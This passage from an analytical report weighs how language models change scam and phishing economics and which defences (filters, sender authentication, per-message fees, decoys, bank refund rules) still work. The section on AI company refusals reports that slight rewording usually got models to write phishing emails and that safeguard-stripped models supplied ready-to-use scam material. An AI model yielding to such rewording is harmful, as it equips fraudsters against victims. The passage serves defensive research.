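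Chainalysis's figures also measure revenue rather than profit. An operation that takes in 4.5 times as much may employ 4.5 times as many people. If unlinked operations averaged ten workers and linked ones 45, each worker would bring in about $71,000 or $72,000 in either case. Chainalysis also doesn't subtract what operations pay for accounts, tools and money laundering.

Chainalysis sells tracing data and fraud detection software, and its report recommends one of its own products, so it benefits if people see AI fraud as a fast-growing threat. Its payment data may still be accurate, but outsiders can't easily check how it groups wallets into operations.

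The company also found that the average scam payment rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. According to Investment Executive, it took this as a sign of "more sophisticated targeting and victim profiling". The average could also rise if scams that demand larger payments became more common. Impersonation scams grew very quickly that year, and their average payment rose more than sevenfold. The FBI's records show no similar jump in losses per complaint. Complaints involving cryptocurrency rose by 21% and losses by 22%, so the average loss per complaint hardly changed. The average payment can rise faster than the average loss if victims make fewer but larger payments, but the two measures together don't show that each victim is losing more.

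### What phishing services sell

The same report describes a service called Lighthouse, which sold kits for making fake websites to people with little technical skill. Customers could choose from hundreds of templates and buy help with setting up web addresses and avoiding detection. Security researchers at Cisco Talos found prices of $50 for full development, $30 for a proxy and $20 for updates. Over three years, Lighthouse received more than 7,000 cryptocurrency deposits worth over $1.5 million, an average of about $214 per deposit.

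Customers used such kits to send Americans up to 330,000 texts a day about unpaid road tolls. Google, which sued the operators in November 2025, alleged that the wider scheme took $1 billion over three years. The number of victims is less clear. According to the Chainalysis report, the scheme duped over a million people, but Burns Koven testified about more than a million "potential victims".

Toll scam texts are a mass attack, tailored to a group at most. Someone who receives a text about a toll in their state may well have driven on that road, so the scammer doesn't need to know anything about them. The FTC reports that complaints about government impersonation rose by 40% in 2025, partly because of these texts. So some of the recent growth in fraud came from the old approach of mass messaging, with better templates and cheaper delivery.

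Some services, such as the software Di Girolamo examined, do automate individual conversations, but nobody has published figures on what their customers gained. An AI company such as OpenAI can see what a scammer asks its model to do but usually can't see what the victims paid. Chainalysis can see the payments but not the messages. Neither company can tell whether the scammers would have earned less without a model.

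A Brooklyn case shows how valuable personal information can be when it identifies the right people, even without AI. In December 2025, prosecutors charged a man with stealing nearly $16 million by posing as customer service at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The conspirators allegedly obtained customers' details through bribery, and an employee in India allegedly accepted $250,000. The breach exposed almost 70,000 customers, so the bribe came to about $3.60 and the alleged thefts to about $230 for each customer exposed.

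At $3.60, the information cost over a hundred times as much as the automated web research in the German phishing experiment. But it identified people who held cryptocurrency and had a reason to take the call, which a web search can rarely do. These figures are based on allegations, and other criminals may have paid for or profited from the same data. Even so, they suggest that a stolen customer list can be worth far more than a cheaper way to write to strangers.

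### Workers and languages

No public record tracks the number of victims per scam worker over time. According to FindKnowDo's *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis*, a congressional committee put the workforce of Southeast Asia's scam centers at up to 300,000 trafficked laborers. Chainalysis expects its estimate of worldwide cryptocurrency scam revenue for 2025 to exceed $17 billion. If all of that had gone to those centers, they would have taken in about $57,000 per worker. Without a comparable figure from before 2023, we can't tell whether AI models have raised revenue per worker.

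Since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the week of the Chinese New Year holiday, according to Chainalysis data adjusted for trends and seasons. AI models can run through the holiday, so the drop suggests that these scams still depend on staff. Those staff could be money launderers or extraction specialists rather than the people who chat with victims, though, and some victims may be on holiday too. If models were taking over the conversations, the drop might shrink from year to year, but Chainalysis doesn't report its size for each year.

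Evidence on languages is just as thin. The FBI received complaints from more than 200 countries in 2025, including 5,764 from Japan and 2,686 from Brazil, but these figures depend on who thinks to complain to an American agency, and the FBI's tables don't record the language of the scam. Lighthouse's customers reached at least 121 countries, but they used templates, which need translating only once. The trafficked worker who chatted with people in at least 17 countries is better evidence that software lets one person work across languages. But to show that scams have spread into more languages, police in countries such as Japan or Brazil would need to find that long, conversational scams in the local language became more common after translation models arrived.

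### Records that would settle the question

The prediction of higher revenue per operation has the most support, but that support is only a correlation, which differences in the operations' size could explain. Younger people's average investment losses have fallen, which slightly supports the prediction about victims with modest sums to lose, but very large losses have grown, which counts against it. Scammers use translation and chat tools, so it is plausible that each worker reaches more victims and that scams cover more languages, but no figures yet show either.

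Better data on the size of losses would help most in determining who is being targeted. Averages can mislead badly. If nine people lose $1,000 each and one loses $1 million, the average is $100,900. Ten more losses of $1,000 would cut the average almost in half, even though scammers took just as much from the largest victim. The FBI could publish the number of complaints in each range of losses, by type of scam and by year. A survey that asked a random sample of people about their losses and savings would also count small losses that victims don't report.

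Account books would show whether AI raises profit. Police who raid a compound could look for accounts like those leaked from the pharmacy program Rx-Promotion, ideally with wages, software bills and takings for each team. The most useful books would come from an operation that gave AI tools to some teams before others, because the teams without them would provide a comparison.

Only contact logs can separate the effect of reaching more people from the effect of persuading more of them. A log of everyone a worker approached, who replied, how long each conversation lasted and who paid would directly show the density of viable targets and the time spent on people who never paid. Such logs probably exist, since managers who set monthly quotas and monitor their workers with software have good reason to keep them.

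## Defences that act before a victim replies

A defence that works before anyone replies can raise a scammer's cost of making contact or reduce the density of viable targets, d. It reduces d by keeping messages out of inboxes or making people harder to fool. Many of these defences date from when scammers sent everybody the same message, and cheap tailoring weakens some much more than others.

### Filters based on familiar text

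If thousands of people receive the same email and some of them report it, a filter can store a fingerprint of the text or links and block every further copy. For the ordinary phishing email in their experiment, Heiding and colleagues started with spam from their own inboxes, but many email programs blocked it, often because somebody had already reported the text or links. They reworded it until every program they tested let it through.

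A person can't easily reword a million emails, but a language model that tailors each message writes a different text every time. A filter that compares incoming messages with earlier ones then has no copy to match.

Other filters learn what phishing generally looks like, so they don't need an exact copy. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, scored ten such detectors on a scale where 1 means perfect sorting and 0 means no better than chance. Nine of the ten scored lower on phishing written by models than on phishing written by people, and the best one fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The two sets of emails came from different collections, so some of the drop may be due to other differences between them.

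A stricter comparison tested detectors on the same 1,600 phishing messages, rewritten in different ways. The best detector scored 0.74 when the rewriting mostly swapped in synonyms, but 0.46 when a model rewrote the messages more freely. Another detector's score fell from 0.57 to 0.01. The freely rewritten messages that the detectors missed had the same purpose but contained far fewer explicit requests to log in or hand over information.

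### Filters based on the sender

Rewriting an email doesn't change where it comes from, so mail providers can still check the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. They use three standards. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC checks that the domain the reader sees matches one that SPF or DKIM has confirmed. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require this match for direct email. They also tell senders to keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. If a bulk sender fails the SPF check, Gmail temporarily limits how fast its mail gets through, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

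Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 75% after the company began requiring some form of authentication. Stricter rules for bulk senders followed in 2024. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figures for the effect of those rules, which show a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages, with 265 billion fewer in 2024. These results don't measure fraud, and a scammer can still register a new domain and authenticate it correctly.

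A scammer can't easily send email from somebody else's domain. A tailored email may name a real coworker and a real project, but it can't come from the coworker's address unless the attacker has broken into an account or the coworker's employer has left its domain unprotected. Better text doesn't change the sender's address. When Heiding and colleagues sent emails from their own domain, suspicious participants mentioned the sender more often than anything else.

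Limits on volume still work, because replacing blocked domains costs about a cent per email. At that price, Storm's pharmacy campaign would have cost about $3.5 million to send, more than a thousand times the value of its orders. But another cent matters much less to an attacker who already spends three or four cents researching and writing each email.

Tailoring may reduce complaints, but probably not by enough to protect a domain for long. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, about 25% of people said they would report the least detailed emails, and 16% said they would report the most detailed ones. Even if only one in fifty of that 16% actually did so, the sender would exceed Google's 0.3% limit. Attackers therefore still have to keep replacing their domains.

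### A language model as the filter

Heiding and colleagues also used language models to detect phishing. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the sender, subject and text of 381 emails and asked how likely each was to be suspicious. The model flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones.

The detector caught all 310 tailored emails, including nine by human experts, and 43 of the 53 ordinary phishing emails (81%). The result for tailored emails is encouraging, but the researchers' own tool produced 301 of them from the same template, so they may have been unusually alike. Real attackers would use many different tools and could test their emails against a detector before sending them.

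Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to establish a usable false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate email would still get all 18 right about one time in 20. To show that its rate is below 0.1%, a detector would have to classify about 3,000 legitimate emails without a mistake.

Small differences in this rate matter because legitimate email is far more common than phishing. UC San Diego Health, a hospital system with some 23,000 employees, receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). The article suggests that roughly 15,000 malicious emails could still get through. If so, a detector as good as Claude would catch about 14,600 of them. The next table shows how many false alarms it would also raise.

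| Share of legitimate emails wrongly flagged | False alarms a month | False alarms for each phishing email caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 150,000 | 10 |
| 15% | 2.2 million | 154 |

At 1%, staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The detector could still be useful if it added a note to suspicious emails instead of blocking them, or if it checked only emails from new senders.

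### Charging for each message

Dwork and Naor (1993), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed making senders spend computing time on each email. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle based on the message, the time and the recipient's address, and the recipient's mail program would discard any email without a correct answer. Solving a puzzle might take ten seconds and checking the answer a hundredth of a second.

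In one of Dwork and Naor's puzzles, the sender receives a number x and a large prime number p, and must find a number y whose square leaves the same remainder as x when divided by p. Finding y takes roughly a thousand multiplications for a prime of the size they suggest, but checking it takes only one. Because each recipient's address produces a different puzzle, a spammer can't reuse an answer. A puzzle that takes ten seconds would hardly inconvenience someone writing to a friend, but it would limit one computer to 8,640 emails a day. Dwork and Naor exempted anyone on the recipient's list of frequent correspondents, and let approved bulk senders pay a fee to skip the puzzle.

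The puzzle must be hard enough to stop spammers without stopping everyone else. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, first assumed that spammers bought their own computers. A machine cost about a dollar a day to run, and a spammer might want another dollar in profit. If spammers could again charge 0.1 cents per email, the earlier high, they would earn the two dollars by sending 2,000 emails a day. To keep them to that number, each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds.

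Botnets made the problem worse, because a spammer who hijacks a computer gets its processing time for free. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines. On that assumption, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take almost six minutes to solve.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, but some sent many more. Records from a large British internet provider showed that the two daily limits would have kept about 0.6% to 1.6% of customers from sending some of their email. Many people switch on their computer just before they write, so it can't work on puzzles all day as a hijacked machine can. When Laurie and Clayton turned the daily limits into hourly ones, 5% to 13% of legitimate users would have had trouble.

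Adam Back, who had independently invented a similar scheme called hashcash, objected that the calculation ignored the option of requiring proof of work only for the first email between two people. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might change the numbers but would add many complications. The option would work quite well against fraud, since most scams begin with a message from a stranger, but scammers could still use hijacked computers to do the work at no expense to themselves.

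A fee in real money would avoid the problem of free computing time, although criminals could charge it to stolen accounts. In slides for a talk on their paper, Laurie and Clayton put the cost of a one-cent fee per email at $91 billion a year, which matches their estimate of 25 billion legitimate emails a day.

Even if everyone agreed to pay, the fee would do little against tailored email. The table compares three campaigns, leaving out follow-up and fixed costs. The first uses Laurie and Clayton's figures for ordinary spam in 2004, with $50 for each mortgage customer. The other two use Heiding and colleagues' figure of $136 per successful attack. The cautious one combines the 10.4% click rate from the German experiment with 0.6%, the lowest marketing figure for the share of clicks that bring in money. The generous one combines the 54% click rate among university recruits with the median marketing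 figure, 2.35%.

| | Untailored spam | Tailored, cautious | Tailored, generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails per payment | 33,000 | 1,600 | 79 |
| Income per email | 0.15 cents | 8.5 cents | $1.72 |
| Cost per email | 0.005 cents | 4 cents | 5 cents |
| Profit per email | 0.145 cents | 4.5 cents | $1.67 |
| **Profit after a one-cent fee** | **−0.855 cents** | **3.5 cents** | **$1.66** |

The fee would also turn the invented generic campaign's $3,000 profit into a $7,000 loss, while adding one dollar to the researched campaign's costs. Because the fee depends on the number of people contacted, it gives scammers a reason to send fewer, more tailored messages.

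The cost of replacing blocked domains works like postage that only bad senders pay, because a legitimate company can use one domain for years at almost no cost per email. Blocking domains therefore avoids most of the harm to ordinary senders that Laurie and Clayton found. But if replacing them costs an attacker a cent per email, blocking is no better than a one-cent fee at stopping profitable tailored attacks.

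### Refusals and bans by AI companies

Companies that sell access to models can refuse to help scammers, or close their accounts. Mai and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much help a criminal could get by asking. They asked models fixed sequences of twelve questions about romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. Another model graded the 20,088 answers on a six-point scale.

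Only 5.6% of answers contained ready-to-use material, and about as many contained drafts that needed more work. Two models with their safeguards removed gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of answers. Both were fairly small, so a larger model without safeguards might be more helpful.

Models gave more help when the questions seemed to have a harmless purpose. The researchers tried only simple ways around the safeguards and tested only text, so the results don't show what a determined criminal could get. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused an open request for a phishing email, but a small change in wording usually produced one. The models never refused to research a target. A good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so stricter refusals would also affect honest users.

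Refusing to give scammers advice mostly raises F, because a scammer needs a plan only once. To raise C, a company has to interrupt the messages to individual victims, but models are much less reliable at refusing to write those messages than at refusing to give advice.

Closing scammers' accounts can add substantially to the cost of a conversation if it happens often enough. Suppose replacing an account takes an hour, which is within Musser's range, and a compound worker's time is worth $2 an hour. Closing each account after 1,000 conversations adds 0.2 cents to the cost of each conversation. Closing each one after ten adds 20 cents, more than 13 times the average cost of the model in Squire's experiment.

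At that point the scammer would probably switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. No company can read those requests or close the account. Chen and colleagues note that screening works only on services that can read the requests. Small open models were already good enough for the German phishing experiment, and as these models improve, bans will hinder scammers even less.

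### Training staff to recognise phishing

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this method on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, the hospital system sent each employee one test email a month, using ten different emails in all. Four groups saw different kinds of lesson when they clicked, and a control group saw only an error page.

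Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, 1.7 percentage points more than in the trained groups. The choice of email made a much bigger difference. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a notice about vacation policy. Over the whole trial, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

The effect was small partly because few people read the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who saw one without finishing it, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Adapting the lesson to the email the person had just clicked on made almost no difference. How recently someone had completed the hospital's annual security course didn't matter either.

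The trial is strong evidence about training as employers usually provide it. Ho and colleagues also cite an earlier trial with 14,000 employees in which training had no benefit and may have done harm. Neither result rules out a benefit from lessons that people finish. The hospital's test emails were not tailored to individuals, so we don't know whether training works better or worse against tailored emails.

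In the profit formula, training lowers d. If payments fell by the same proportion as clicks, about an eighth, profit from the invented generic campaign would drop from $3,000 to $500, but profit per email in the generous tailored example would fall only from $1.67 to $1.45. An attacker trying to get into a hospital's computers may need only one click. At the average rates in the trial, emailing all 19,789 employees once would produce about 2,400 clicks with training and 2,700 without it.

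### Limiting personal information

People can also make themselves harder to research. Heiding and colleagues suggest first removing information that helps attackers but is of little use to the person it describes. A researcher might remove an old page naming their colleagues but keep a public list of publications, which may help them find work. The team expects that most people could remove some information with little downside, but did not test whether this would protect anyone.

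Making personal information slower to find used to be a defence. Heiding and colleagues spent 23 minutes researching each person by hand, which costs about $13.50 at the average American wage. Doubling that time would have cost an attacker another $13.50 per person. In the German experiment, automated research cost about two cents per person, so doubling the work would add only two cents. Hiding information now helps mainly if the attacker can't find it at all, or finds details about the wrong person.

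Czybik and colleagues' results suggest that if hiding all of a target's personal information forced an attacker to send a generic email instead of a tailored one, clicks would fall by about 43%. That is a much larger relative reduction than the hospital achieved with training.

Removing only some public details looks less promising, because tailored emails worked best on the employees with the shortest profiles. Employers could stop publishing who works with whom on which project, the details that helped most in Francia and colleagues' survey. But an email that names only the employer can still work, and an attacker can often learn the employer from a work email address.

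Individuals also can't remove information that a company holds about them. Even if the customers in the Coinbase case had deleted every social media account, the thieves would still have known who owned cryptocurrency. A company could protect its customers better by storing less data and limiting which employees can see it.

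## Defences that act after a victim replies

After a victim replies, defenders can still waste the scammer's effort or disrupt payment. Wasting effort hurt scammers most when people wrote every message. The bank accounts scammers use to collect money may now be a better target, because language models have done little to make them cheaper.

### How many decoys it takes

Herley ended his 2012 paper by suggesting that defenders plant decoys among the people a scammer contacts. Decoys work by lowering the density of viable targets. Volunteers known as scambaiters already answered Nigerian scam emails by hand for fun, but hardly anyone had tried to do it on a scale that would reduce scammers' profits.

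In one of Herley's examples, G is 20 times C. When density falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the share of the population that the attacker successfully robs falls 45-fold. If decoys cause that change, the number of real victims would fall only about 4.5-fold, because the decoys make the population ten times larger.

Enough decoys make the scam unprofitable. A scammer who can't tell decoys from real people breaks even when the density of viable targets is C/(G + C), or when G/C targets yield nothing for each one who pays. The table applies this to a gain of $1,000. The last column assumes the defender spends two cents to run each decoy on a language model.

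| Cost to the scammer of a wasted conversation (C) | Decoys needed per paying victim | Cost to the defender |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50 | $1 |
| $2 | 500 | $10 |
| 20 cents | 5,000 | $100 |
| 2 cents | 50,000 | $1,000 |

Real people who reply and then back out count towards these totals. If 20 people back out for every one who pays, 30 decoys are enough to remove the profit when C is $20.

A dollar's worth of decoy software uses up $1,000 worth of a human scammer's labor. But if the scammer uses a model that costs as little as the decoy's, the defender has to spend $1,000 to cancel a gain of $1,000, and could refund the victim for the same amount. Each decoy also needs a phone number or profile that a scammer will find and contact.

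The same change occurs in the invented generic campaign, which makes $3,000 when a fruitless conversation costs $5, so 600 decoys would wipe out its profit. At 1.5 cents per conversation, the average in the furniture experiment, the profit rises to about $8,000, and wiping it out would take more than half a million decoys.

### Making scam software work harder

*Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) describes TokenTrap, a system meant to make conversation expensive for scammers again. It answers a suspected scam agent with a harmless request that takes a lot of computing, such as a hard mathematical problem. In one test, a supervisor model split the problem between two workers and passed their combined answer to an auditor, which kept rejecting it. Fifteen rounds used 249,813 tokens.

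The researchers ran a small open model on one graphics card and did not estimate a cost in dollars, so the next table uses three possible prices. The highest is the input price for GPT-4 in the study of phishing emails built from Instagram posts. The price for a small model would probably be nearer the lowest.

| Price per million tokens | 15 rounds | 50 rounds (866,520 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 2.5 cents | 9 cents |
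| $1 | 25 cents | 87 cents |
| $10 | $2.50 | $8.67 |

At $1 per million tokens, fifteen rounds would cost about 17 times as much as an average furniture conversation. Even so, a scammer who takes $70 from each victim could have 280 trapped conversations per payment before losing money. At $1,000 per victim, that number would rise to 4,000.

Scammers could weaken the trap further by limiting the number of turns. In a version with a single agent, the first five rounds used only 6,976 tokens, which cost 0.7 cents at the middle price. Most of the cost came later, when the agent had to reread a long history before each reply. The simulated furniture buyers typically paid after three exchanges, so a scammer selling furniture would lose few sales by ending every chat after ten. A romance scammer could not stop so early, but could cap the length of each reply or have the software ignore requests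 unrelated to romance or money. Xing and colleagues accept that attackers may use such limits.

A more basic problem with the test is that the researchers built the agents they trapped. They instructed the auditor to be extremely strict, and it demanded mathematical proofs, which a furniture scammer has no reason to require. When they replaced it with a cooperative reviewer, the agents finished in one round and used 8,217 tokens, compared with 921,548 over 50 rounds with the strict auditor.

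TokenTrap's elaborate design also added little. When a generic request to continue was sent 50 times instead, each version used about 1.3 million tokens, at least as many as TokenTrap. The high token use came from running a model for 50 long rounds, and the experiment did not test whether a real scam agent would stay that long.

### Decoys that expose mule accounts

If a decoy keeps a scammer convinced for long enough, the scammer reveals where to send the money. A bank can then close that account before a real victim pays into it. Satyam and colleagues describe a language-model system that had more than 2,600 exchanges with real scammers. Scammers revealed payment details in about 32% of the conversations that developed far enough.

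They used these results to design a game in which a scammer talks to somebody who may be a victim or a decoy. After each exchange, the scammer sees a cue that looks normal, ambiguous or suspicious. Victims give a normal cue 70% of the time and a suspicious one 5% of the time. For decoys, the figures are 20% and 30%. The scammer combines these cues using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. If 30% of the people in the game are decoys, the scammer starts out 70% sure of facing a victim. After one suspicious cue, that falls to:

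**(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 28%**

The scammer gains 100 points for a payment and loses 20 for giving up. Each exchange with a decoy also loses the scammer 5 points, while exchanges with real victims lose none. The decoy has to decide how hard to push for account details. If the scammer is bad at spotting decoys, a decoy that pushes gets account details in 22.9% of conversations, compared with 9.9% for a patient one. But pushing also looks suspicious, and nearly all of this advantage disappears if the scammer gets modestly better at spotting decoys.

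When 30% of the people a scammer talks to are decoys, the scammer earns an average of 28 points per conversation. The average falls as decoys become more common, and scamming becomes unprofitable at about 58%. Decoys collect the most accounts at around 45%, because above that level scammers abandon so many conversations that few decoys reach the payment stage.

The simulation's break-even point of 58% decoys depends heavily on the assumed cost of a conversation. Ten exchanges with a decoy cost the scammer 50 points, half of what a payment brings in. In the furniture experiment, a payment was worth up to 4,700 times as much as a conversation cost. At 30% decoys, the simulated scammer gained an average of 53 points from each victim and lost 32 on each decoy. With those figures, Herley's formula puts the break-even point at 62% decoys, close to the simulation's 58%. If a conversation with a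 decoy cost a hundredth as much, decoys would have to make up 99.4% of the people the scammer talks to for the scammer to break even.

The game also leaves out the decoy's most useful effect on the scammer's income. When a decoy exposes a mule account, the defender gains 150 points but the scammer's score doesn't change. Suppose instead that talking is free and that the scammer loses the value of one payment for each exposed account. Decoys exposed an account in 22.9% of conversations, so the scammer would lose about 23 points per decoy on average, and scamming would stop being profitable at around 70% decoys. If an account were worth ten payments, 19% would be enough, but a mule can be used only once or twice, so the value is probably closer to one payment than ten. This calculation assumes that the scammer doesn't become more cautious, which a real one probably would.

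A second simulation does track the accounts. The scammer starts with 50 and can't replace them, and the campaign ends when they are gone. Cutting the cost of each exchange to an eighth raised the scammer's average earnings from 29 to 40 points per conversation, but the scammer stayed longer with decoys and lost the accounts sooner. Multiplying average earnings by the number of conversations gives about 22,000 points in both cases, so the lower cost brought no overall gain.

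When the scammer made eight times as many contacts and the number of decoys stayed the same, total earnings rose almost sevenfold, because the scammer reached far more real victims for every account lost. To prevent this, defenders would have to add decoys as fast as scammers add conversations.

Satyam and colleagues also conclude that defenders win if both sides improve at the same pace. Their evidence is weak. In every step of the "equal-pace" comparison after the starting point, the decoys are rated higher at imitating victims than the scammers are at spotting decoys. One step, for example, sets the decoys' skill at 0.75 and the scammers' at 0.5, on scales from 0 to 1. Even equal numbers would not guarantee an equal contest, because the scales measure different things. The researchers present their thresholds as properties of the model, not as forecasts.

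### When card networks cut off sellers

The shops that advertised through spam depended on banks to handle their payments, and these banks were even harder to replace than mule accounts. The 2011 study of their sales traced 76 test purchases to just 13 banks, three of which handled payment for more than 95% of the goods advertised in spam. Only one new bank appeared during another four months of test orders.

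*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains why sellers could not easily switch banks. A shop that takes cards needs an account with a bank that collects the money from the customer's bank. If customers dispute their payments after the shop has vanished, the shop's bank has to cover the loss. Few banks therefore accept risky sellers, and those that do commonly hold back 10% of revenue for three to six months as security. EvaPharmacy's revenue was about $2.4 million a month, so at that rate its bank could have been holding as much as $1.4 million. A seller whose bank closed the account could lose all the money held back and then spend weeks finding another bank, whereas replacing a blocked web address took minutes and cost a few dollars.

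The card networks began to use this weakness in 2011. Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeits. Brand owners placed test orders to find out which bank was taking the money, then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales programs for two years. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a program after one of its accounts had stopped taking payments.

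| Result of the next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Same bank took the payment | 36% | 10% |
| Different bank took the payment | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced programs to change banks and put few out of business. Counterfeit software was an exception. Complainants targeted every software program and every new account, and purchases ended after 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. Soon afterwards, someone on a Russian-language forum wrote that all of these software programs had closed. Complaints about pharmacies were less thorough, and most pharmacies found another bank.

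Sellers also found ways to avoid complaints. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, but this also drove away real customers. One advertiser reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Two software programs stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their accounts. Pharmacies also labelled sales as groceries or cosmetics, and the share with a false label rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in early to mid-2012. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes a later stage in which rogue payment companies shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

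Most fraudsters ask for bank transfers or cryptocurrency rather than card payments, which the victim can dispute. A money mule's account is easier to obtain than a merchant's because banks don't examine the mule's business, but a bank can still close the mule's account.

### Making banks pay for scams

In October 2024, the UK began requiring banks to refund most people tricked by scammers into making a domestic bank transfer. The industry calls this authorised push payment (APP) fraud because the account holder approves the payment. The maximum refund is £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally.

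A refund takes nothing from the scammer, so the refund rule can reduce fraud only by giving banks a reason to prevent it. When a bank stops a payment, it lowers d, because somebody who would have paid no longer can, and when it finds a mule account, it makes cash-out more expensive. Receiving banks had little financial reason to look for mule accounts until they became liable for half of each refund.

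Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, estimates that the value of these scams was 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a drop of about £73 million a year. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, so the net benefit was £17 million to £29 million a year.

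The rule's share of the drop is harder to estimate, because every bank had to follow it at the same time, which left no comparison group. Frontier Economics relied partly on banks' stated reasons for acting and partly on the finding that fraud fell most at the banks where it had been highest. The rule could explain that pattern, but banks often do better after an unusually bad year anyway. Fraud might also have grown without the rule, in which case the estimate is too low. The evaluation could not yet count many investment scams, because victims often take a long time to realise they have been scammed.

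More recent figures suggest that the improvement may not have lasted, although they aren't directly comparable with the evaluation's. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports data from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, for the first half of 2026. APP losses rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, and cases rose 25% to 138,345. UK Finance includes international payments and larger companies, which the refund rule doesn't cover, and it counts a case when the bank closes it, sometimes long after the payment.

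Refunds don't seem to have made customers much more careless. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) reports that the regulator, the PSR, saw no evidence of significant moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the loss. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care (PSR, 2026). One likely reason is that few people knew about the protection. In a survey cited by Frontier Economics, 24% of consumers were aware of it.

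### Name checks, delays and cryptocurrency

Many British banks also check whether the name a customer enters for a transfer matches the name on the receiving account, and warn the customer if it doesn't. This makes it harder to pass off a mule's account as belonging to a builder or a tax office. It doesn't help if the scammer gives the mule's real name and explains it, for example by claiming the mule is the company's accountant.

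Scammers can use cryptocurrency to get around the name check. A scammer can ask the victim to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, move money into it from their bank, buy cryptocurrency and send it on. The exchange account may be in the victim's own name, in which case the name matches. The payment to the scammer then happens outside the banking system.

The British refund rule doesn't cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and usually doesn't cover payments between two accounts owned by the same person. About 31% of the claims reported in the first 18 months fell outside the rule. Banks refunded 97% of the claims inside it, according to the PSR, but only 65% of all APP losses by value. Frontier Economics thinks some fraud may have moved to payments the rule leaves out, but couldn't measure how much. Romance-baiting already depends heavily on cryptocurrency, so the rule probably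 does least about the scams with the largest losses. The regulator planned to begin a formal consultation on the gaps in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

Delaying a payment can also interrupt a scam, by giving the victim time to talk to a friend and the bank time to investigate. The delays fall mostly on honest customers, because scams are a tiny share of all payments. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a scam, and a bank's system catches 80% of scams but also holds up 0.5% of honest payments. Out of every 100,000 payments, it would catch eight scams and delay about 500 honest payments, or more than 60 for each scam caught. Delaying only large payments to new recipients would affect fewer honest customers, but scammers could ask for smaller amounts. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had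 made some payments more troublesome, but it found limited evidence of serious harm to customers or businesses.

Singapore uses delays in two ways. Since December 2024, its banks have had to block high-risk transactions for at least 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token, which hinders thieves who have just taken over an account. Banks and phone companies that neglect duties like this one must compensate victims of certain phishing scams, but the scheme doesn't cover people who approved the payment themselves. The second delay is meant for such people. Since July 2025, police have been able to restrict a person's bank account for 30 days at a time if they believe the person is about to pay a scammer and won't listen to warnings. This could prevent a romance-baiting loss that a refund rule would only compensate, but it also lets police override an adult's decision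 about their own money.

Australia and the EU have put more of the responsibility on the companies that carry the scammer's messages. A 2025 Australian law lets the government require banks, phone companies and online platforms to take reasonable steps against scams, with large fines for those that don't. A victim can seek compensation from a company that has broken its duties, but has no automatic right to a refund. Banks in the euro area have had to check payees' names on euro transfers since October 2025. A month later, EU negotiators agreed that banks should refund customers who pay a scammer posing as their bank. Online platforms would have to repay the bank if they knew about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it.

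Making platforms pay makes sense if they can stop scams more cheaply than banks can. UK Finance traced 58% of British APP cases in the first half of 2026 to online platforms and 16% to phone networks. UK Finance represents the banks, which would benefit if others shared the cost. Still, a platform can remove a false profile before it reaches thousands of people, while a bank has to stop each payment separately.

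The United States has been more reluctant to shift losses from victims to banks. A Senate investigation found that the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle refunded only about one in ten APP scam claims in 2023. In *GOP fraud plan*, Pape (2026) reports that Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee supported giving banks more time before they release deposited funds, but declined to make them liable for scam payments that customers authorise. More time could help a bank catch a mule before the money leaves, but a bank that isn't liable for the stolen money it receives has less reason to look for it.

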